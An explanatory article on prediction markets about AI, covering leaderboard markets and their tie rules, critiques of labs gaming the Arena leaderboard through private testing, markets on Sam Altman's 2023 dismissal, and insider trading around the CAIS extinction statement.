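In mid-December the price was 72%, so traders still gave NO about a 28% chance. Around New Year a trader found GPT-5.2 in 14th place in the Arena's text ranking, below the older GPT-5.1. Another found it in 24th place with style control off, while Gemini 3 was first. Gen called GPT-5.2 "a real stinker" and resolved the market YES.

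GPT-5.2 was not close to first place, so Gen never had to use the new rule for a near-tie. YES is also defensible, though not certain, under the original rule. Arena votes measure which answers people prefer, not accuracy or reliability. GPT-5.2 ranked higher on the Arena's separate board for web development, although Gen had said on 12 December that this would not be enough for NO. A stricter creator could have found that no model was "undoubtedly" the best and resolved the market on ChatGPT's popularity. Gen did not mention asking an expert. For 2026, Gen turned to questions about market share, which would be "less vibesy".

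### Which AI was best at the end of 2025?

The user strutheo set Manifold's market *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* to resolve the same way as Kalshi's contract on the Arena leaderboard, except in a tie.

In January 2025, Manifold traders gave OpenAI a 60% chance of having the best model and Google 16%. Google led by 34% to 25% in early April, 52% to 19% in July and 82% to 12% by mid-December.

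The January price looks like a mistake even without hindsight. A week into that month, Google was slightly ahead on Polymarket, at 36% to 33%, according to the description of Moscow25's Manifold market *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025). Google's probability was less than half as high in strutheo's market, which then had only 65 traders. The tie rules differed, but not enough to explain the gap.

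By July, one trader had argued that Google and OpenAI were so close that whichever released a model nearest to 31 December would win. The trader favoured Google because it released models slightly more often and seemed to care more about the leaderboard. The trader was right about Google but wrong about timing, since GPT-5.2 came out more than three weeks after Gemini 3 and still finished far behind it.

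Google probably won strutheo's market. The Kalshi contract used the ranking with style control removed, which Gemini 3 led at New Year. The trading app Robinhood offered the same contract as *Best AI at the end of 2025*, and Gemini's price there later reached 98 cents. A tie with another company is therefore unlikely, since a tie would have paid nobody. Polymarket used the ranking with style control on, and its market also resolved to Google, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*.

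### Who wins a tie

These markets had different rules for a tie between Google and OpenAI. Under Kalshi's 2024 rule, two companies that shared first rank both lost. Kalshi clarified in March 2024, when two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were tied at the top, that a company would not lose because two of its own models shared first rank. Kalshi's end-2025 contract kept the rule that a tie between companies pays nobody. When a trader asked what strutheo would do if Kalshi paid neither company, strutheo promised to resolve both answers at 50%. Moscow25 promised to name joint winners, who would presumably have split the payout, since the prices in Moscow25's market added up to about 100%.

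Polymarket's December 2025 market resolved by score and broke ties alphabetically, so Google would beat OpenAI in a tie. Kalshi also added tiebreakers for later contracts. Its *TOPMODEL* lists them as the higher score, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release.

The table shows what a share in Google would pay in two kinds of tie.

| Rule | Same rank, but OpenAI's score is higher | Same rank and same score |
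|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, 2024 and end of 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
| strutheo | Half | Half |
| Moscow25 | Joint winner, probably half | Joint winner, probably half |
| Polymarket, December 2025 | Nothing | Full payout |
| Kalshi, later contracts | Nothing | Depends on votes, then release date |

Most ties are in rank, because two models can share a rank whenever the likely ranges of their scores overlap. Alphabetical order would therefore matter much less often than the choice between rank and score.

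### The market whose creator left

LCBOB, who created the exact-month GPT-5 market, also asked how long Google would stay first, in Manifold's *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position*. The title mentioned a period of at least a week, but the description required Google to have been first for the whole month before a given date. The description's example was about OpenAI losing the top position, apparently because LCBOB had copied it from another market.

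LCBOB stopped using the site, and after more than three months a trader asked the moderators to step in. The trader had rebuilt the ranking history from the Arena's Twitter posts. These showed that Gemini-Exp-1206 took first place on 6 December 2024 and that Google models held it until xAI's Grok 3 overtook them on 18 February 2025. The trader asked for both 1 January and 1 February to resolve YES. A moderator replied that this type of market could have only one right answer, so the trader settled for February. Traders had already put February at 85%, and the market resolved to it on 15 April 2025.

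February was the sensible answer to the question in the market's title, because it was the last date on the list before Google lost the lead. Read literally, though, the rules would have ruled February out, because they said that once one date failed, every later date failed too. OpenAI was still first on 5 December, according to Good Judgment Open's forecasting question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, so Google had not led for the whole month before 1 January. With 12 traders and an obvious favourite, nobody seems to have objected.

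### Can labs game the leaderboard?

Settling a market by the leaderboard removes the creator's judgement, but the ranking has its own problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, examined data covering 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. It found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 during the same three months. The version Meta put forward came second on the leaderboard, according to the abstract of a later revision of the paper. Meta released a different version to the public. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Llama 4 model to rank near the top.

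Picking the best of several scores favours luck as well as quality. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. They did, and with margins of about 20 points, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The objection still stands, because a company that can choose between the two scores will publish the higher one.

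The Arena replied better on the size of the effect. In the paper's simulation, private testing raised the best score by 50 to 100 points, but that figure depends on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary. The Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in after release. It also argued that testing helps companies find their best model, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score. The Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes.

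Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, and that training on such data could help a model do well there. In one experiment, such training raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena objected that this benchmark used an AI judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test privately if there was capacity.

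The Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said had a 40.9% share rather than the researchers' 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper counts models with only their weights public separately, at 29.7%, and adding them brings the total to almost 39%, so most of this disagreement is about definitions. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

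Even the Arena's 11 points could matter in a close race. On 5 February 2026 Google's best model led xAI's by 12 points, 1,487 to 1,475, according to Good Judgment Open (2026). Google and OpenAI both tested models privately, so some of the advantage may cancel out between them. A market that pays on the published ranking can still resolve correctly if the ranking is biased, but its price is a forecast of which company will top the leaderboard, and that may not be the company with the best model.

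### Ranking markets in 2026

In Manifold's January 2026 market *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, the creator used several benchmarks instead of the Arena. The market's six traders gave OpenAI a 51% chance and Google 21%, even though Google led the Arena's text ranking around that time.

Google lost that lead within weeks. Polymarket's market for the end of February, with $22.5 million in trades, resolved against it, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February*. A side market placed Google third, according to Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February*. Google also failed to be the first company to reach a score of 1,500 by the end of June, although its best model was 13 points short in early February. Some traders had paid around 70 cents for YES in that market, according to Accrue's *Will Google be the first company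 to have an AI model hit*.

Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* reported that in April, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic a 51% chance of being first at the end of 2026 and Google 26%. But by 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places in the text ranking, with Carbon on 1,539 points. DeFi Rate noted that Polymarket's contract on Google pays if any of the three finishes first, while a Kalshi contract on Carbon loses if Neon overtakes it.

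## The dismissal of Sam Altman and markets on company events

Public measures such as leaderboards can rarely settle markets on events inside a company, and often only a few people know the facts. After OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, dozens of such markets appeared within days.

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications" (Robison, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim CEO, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned. Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the board, but on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim CEO. Early on Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune (2023). Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign.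 Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

### Odds on Altman's return

Traders in Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* bet on whether he would hold the job at the end of 2024. The market opened in September 2023, and its traders did not see the firing coming. The price was steady through October and collapsed on the day he was fired, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander. A chart embedded in the column showed the price sliding for weeks beforehand, but Alexander thought this was a display error.

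The price rose when the first talks began and fell when they failed. Around then, one trader spent Ṁ20 on YES at 11% to 12%, for shares that would pay about Ṁ170 if the market resolved YES. By September 2024 the market had 633 traders and Ṁ520,000 in trades, and the price was 93%. Altman was still CEO at the end of the year, so the correct answer was YES.

Polymarket and Kalshi ran real-money markets on slightly different questions.

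| Site | What YES required | Prices during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Altman is CEO at the end of 2024 | About 11% after the first talks failed |
| Polymarket | Altman resumes the job by the end of 2023 | 10% after Shear's appointment, 55% a day later |
| Kalshi | OpenAI names Altman its next permanent CEO by the end of 2024 | About 60% from Monday evening, up to 88% on Tuesday |

If Altman had returned in November 2023 and left again in 2024, YES would have won on Polymarket and Kalshi but lost on Manifold. If he had first returned in spring 2024, YES would have lost on Polymarket but could have won on Kalshi and Manifold. One Manifold trader, explaining a cautious price, wrote that Altman could rejoin but leave within a year.

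The Polymarket prices come from two CoinDesk reports, *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) and *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*. On Monday, the price rose from a low of 18 cents around midday to about 50. In a smaller Polymarket contract, traders gave Shear a 68% chance of still being CEO at the end of the week. Together with the 55% for Altman, this implies at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would be back by New Year. So traders who expected a return thought it might well take longer than it did. Even the main contract was small, with 225 traders and $367,000 in trades by the time it ended, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket.

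Kalshi wrote afterwards that its traders had treated Altman's return as "a foregone conclusion" and had been bullish from the start. But its market opened at 4:45 pm on Monday, according to Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024* (2023). By then, the odds on Polymarket had already recovered from their low. A price of 60% is also far from a foregone conclusion. While both markets were open, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket held much the same view.

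### Why the board fired him

Manifold's biggest market on the crisis, with Ṁ1.7 million in trades, was about why the board had fired Altman. For a while, readers could learn almost nothing from its prices, and Alexander blamed the market's design. Anyone could add an answer, and many overlapped, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". The creator had promised to pay out on every true answer.

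Those rules favour vague answers. Suppose one answer is that Altman lied to the board about a colleague, and another is that he was dishonest. The second is true whenever the first is, and in other cases too, so if both cost the same, a trader should buy the second. One user even submitted the board's own phrase about candour, which was almost certain to be "true" but explained nothing, and the creator disqualified it.

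By early December the market had settled. Apart from "we won't know", the top answers were all versions of roughly the same explanation, that the board thought Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of one of them, Helen Toner. The probability was still split among several wordings, and because the answers were not mutually exclusive, nobody could add their prices to find the chance that the explanation was true.

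A rival market had a short list of exclusive answers, whose payouts had to add up to Ṁ1. If its creator decided that the firing was 90% about an attempt to oust a director and 10% about a technical breakthrough, shares in those answers would pay Ṁ0.90 and Ṁ0.10. Alexander preferred this version, which showed clearly that traders favoured the attempt to oust a director over the more exotic theories.

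This design also has drawbacks. The creator has to choose the answers while knowing little, and if none of them turns out to be true, everything ends up under "Other". Splitting the payout makes the prices harder to interpret. A price of 60% could mean that traders see a 60% chance that an answer is the whole explanation, or that they are sure it is 60% of the explanation. Nobody can measure what share of a decision each motive accounts for, so the split depends on the creator's judgement.

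Later testimony suggests that the favourite answer in both markets was too narrow. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman always had an innocuous explanation when directors raised concerns, according to Fortune (2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described other grievances. Altman had told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though Altman said he did not benefit from it.

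Details of testimony by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman, emerged in 2025. Zvi (2025), in *OpenAI*, quoted a news report that Sutskever had written a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". According to a summary of the testimony in the same post, Sutskever and Murati had planned the removal for over a year, so the planning would have begun long before the dispute with Toner. Toner and Sutskever both had reasons to defend their votes, but their accounts are consistent with each other. The dispute over Toner's seat may have triggered the firing, but "for being dishonest", one of the vague answers Alexander had complained about, describes the board's reasons better.

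A narrower question can avoid some of these problems. One creator asked whether information would emerge by mid-2024 that the board had removed Altman over personal issues unrelated to AI. Under the question's rules, for example, stealing money from work or getting a friend hired would count, but lying about business matters would not. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated the firing, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In *AI Evaluation* (2024), a user gave Claude 3 Opus the question and a news report on these findings, and the model put the chance of NO at 80%.

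That question had its own weakness. It would resolve NO if no such information appeared by the deadline, so traders had to bet on what would become public as well as on what had happened. According to the rules, a decision that both changed OpenAI's direction and enriched Altman would also be hard to classify. Altman's ownership of the fund could have raised this problem if he had profited from it.

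Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI* lets traders bet until 2028 on whether the directors in fact achieved their aims and were the main winners. In a copy saved in February 2026, 18 traders gave the theory a 26% chance.

### Did the firing reduce AI risk?

Jonas Vollmer's Manifold market *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk* drew 526 traders and Ṁ200,000 in trades, and stood at 20% in September 2024. Vollmer clarified that the question covered all the events the firing set off, so Altman's return did not cancel it.

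Judging the firing's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the board had kept Altman, and traders imagined very different alternatives. One thought the board would have waited and prepared a better case, or settled for a milder penalty. By that comparison the firing looked like a disaster, because it strengthened Altman's control and turned much of the technology industry against people worried about AI safety. Another trader expected that the board would have slowly lost control anyway, with few people noticing. In that case the public drama helped by drawing regulators' attention to how weakly OpenAI was governed. Alexander could see both sides but found the pessimistic case stronger.

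No later event can show which alternative was right, so Vollmer planned to poll people he trusted on the subject and resolve to the majority view. He mentioned surveying people at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The poll makes the market possible to settle, but it means traders are forecasting the respondents' majority view rather than whether the firing reduced risk. If everyone knew that 40% of the respondents thought it had, the right price would be close to zero, because 40% is not a majority. The planned poll offered only "reduced" and "increased", so someone who thought the firing had made no difference would have had to pick a side. One trader agreed with the case for NO but sold Ṁ1,213 of NO shares, saying they did not know whom Vollmer would ask.

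Traders also disagreed about what the question meant. One asked whether "AI risk" meant extinction or included everyday harms, since the firing could have reduced one and increased the other. Another pointed out that the market was not about whether the board had been right to act, since a justified decision that failed could still have made things worse.

### Insiders and the extinction statement

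During the Altman crisis, a Manifold trader joked that losing a few mana on NO was worth it to learn who the OpenAI insiders were. Insiders had given away a secret on the site six months earlier.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ten days earlier, a new Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew about the plan to publish it, had opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

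Traders quickly pushed the May market down from 50% to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere kept buying YES in bets of around Ṁ300, worth about $3 at the time, and others kept pushing the price back down. When Quinesweeper began buying YES too, some traders suspected a different kind of fraud, in which the creator would buy up shares and then resolve the market wrongly. Manifold promised to correct any false resolution.

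CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. CAIS needed time to collect signatures and prepare for the press, and feared an early leak would weaken the statement's effect. Quinesweeper sold their shares and passed the request on to Manifold without naming CAIS. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information, and suggested ways to make the market less visible. Quinesweeper hid comments and removed the market from public listings, which made traders more curious.

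By then a user called Hyperion had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date, and had told two friends. All three bet heavily on YES. They flooded the comments with jokes to make the high price look like a prank, and some of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55% to keep YES shares cheap. The trader Jack was 95% sure that someone had inside information but thought the date was uncertain, and lost mana by betting against May. The price was still 59% when the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, saw it go public and bought YES up to 92%.

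According to Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, the economist Robin Hanson, whose work underlies much of the theory of prediction markets, considers trading by insiders "the whole point". Insiders know the most, so their bets should bring prices closer to the truth. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that stock markets have to protect household savings and direct capital to companies, whereas the main social product of a prediction market is the information in its prices. They would therefore protect informed trading and ban only questions that tempt traders to influence the outcome.

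The extinction market partly supports Hanson. Outsiders learned that a statement was probably coming, and Jack put the chance of one by June or July at 90% to 95%. But insiders profit by buying before others understand what they know, so they also have a reason to hide it. Several people knew the date a week ahead, yet the price never came close to certainty before publication.

Traders without inside information also lose to those who have it and may stop taking part, which would leave fewer people to correct mistakes. Organisations may become more secretive after a leak. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, argued that even if the market improved forecasts of whether a statement would appear, rushing out the statement would have done more harm to public understanding. In this case the public learned of the statement perhaps a week earlier than it otherwise would have.

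Macey and Enriques's exception for manipulation would also matter a great deal for AI labs. A director who had bet on Altman's dismissal could have voted for it, and an engineer could delay a launch by a day to win a bet. A strict ban on questions that insiders can influence would rule out most markets on release dates and chief executives.

Kalshi barred OpenAI employees and anyone with material, non-public information from trading its Altman contract. The wider law is unclear, according to Morrison Foerster's *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading*, although US regulators and prosecutors have made policing insider trading on these markets a priority. Manifold's FAQ encourages users to bet on their "superior knowledge" of a topic, without distinguishing expertise from secrets learned at work. Manifold apologised to CAIS for the stress its markets had caused, but said it would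 probably still refuse to delete markets to keep information secret.

### Altman's job and OpenAI's listing in 2026

In Manifold's *7. Sam Altman will step aside as CEO of OpenAI*, traders could bet on a prediction for 2026 by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews. He expected OpenAI to want a different leader before going public, and thought outsiders would never learn whether Altman had resigned or been forced out. The market avoids that problem because it depends only on whether Altman leaves. However, it resolves according to Toews's own review of his prediction. Nineteen traders gave it a 13% chance in a copy saved in March 2026.

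Traders also disagreed about when OpenAI would list its shares. Manifold's *Will OpenAI go public in 2026* stood at 24% in a copy saved in May, while on 2 June the real-money odds were 86% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket, according to Dune. News between those dates may explain some of the gap, but the Manifold market was also thin, with only 23 traders and Ṁ1,300 in trades. Later in June the real-money odds fell to 64% on Kalshi and 53% on Polymarket. In June, the monthly odds in Manifold's *When will OpenAI hold its IPO* implied a 46% chance of a listing by the end of the year, much closer to Polymarket's figure, though only five people had traded.

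In Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, users bet on whether Anthropic's expected value after a listing will rise or fall, rather than on a probability. The price follows a futures contract on MNX, a real-money exchange. On 18 November 2026 it was $1,739 billion, and the price in a matching market on OpenAI was $1,506 billion. The Anthropic market had 104 traders and Ṁ3.3 million in trades, far more activity than the listing markets, but its price is weak evidence of what Manifold's users think because it comes from MNX. The fee that one side pays the other is better evidence. Users betting on a fall were paying those betting on a rise about 0.5% a day, which suggests that more mana was on a fall. One trader who had read the rules still did not understand why the price was so high.
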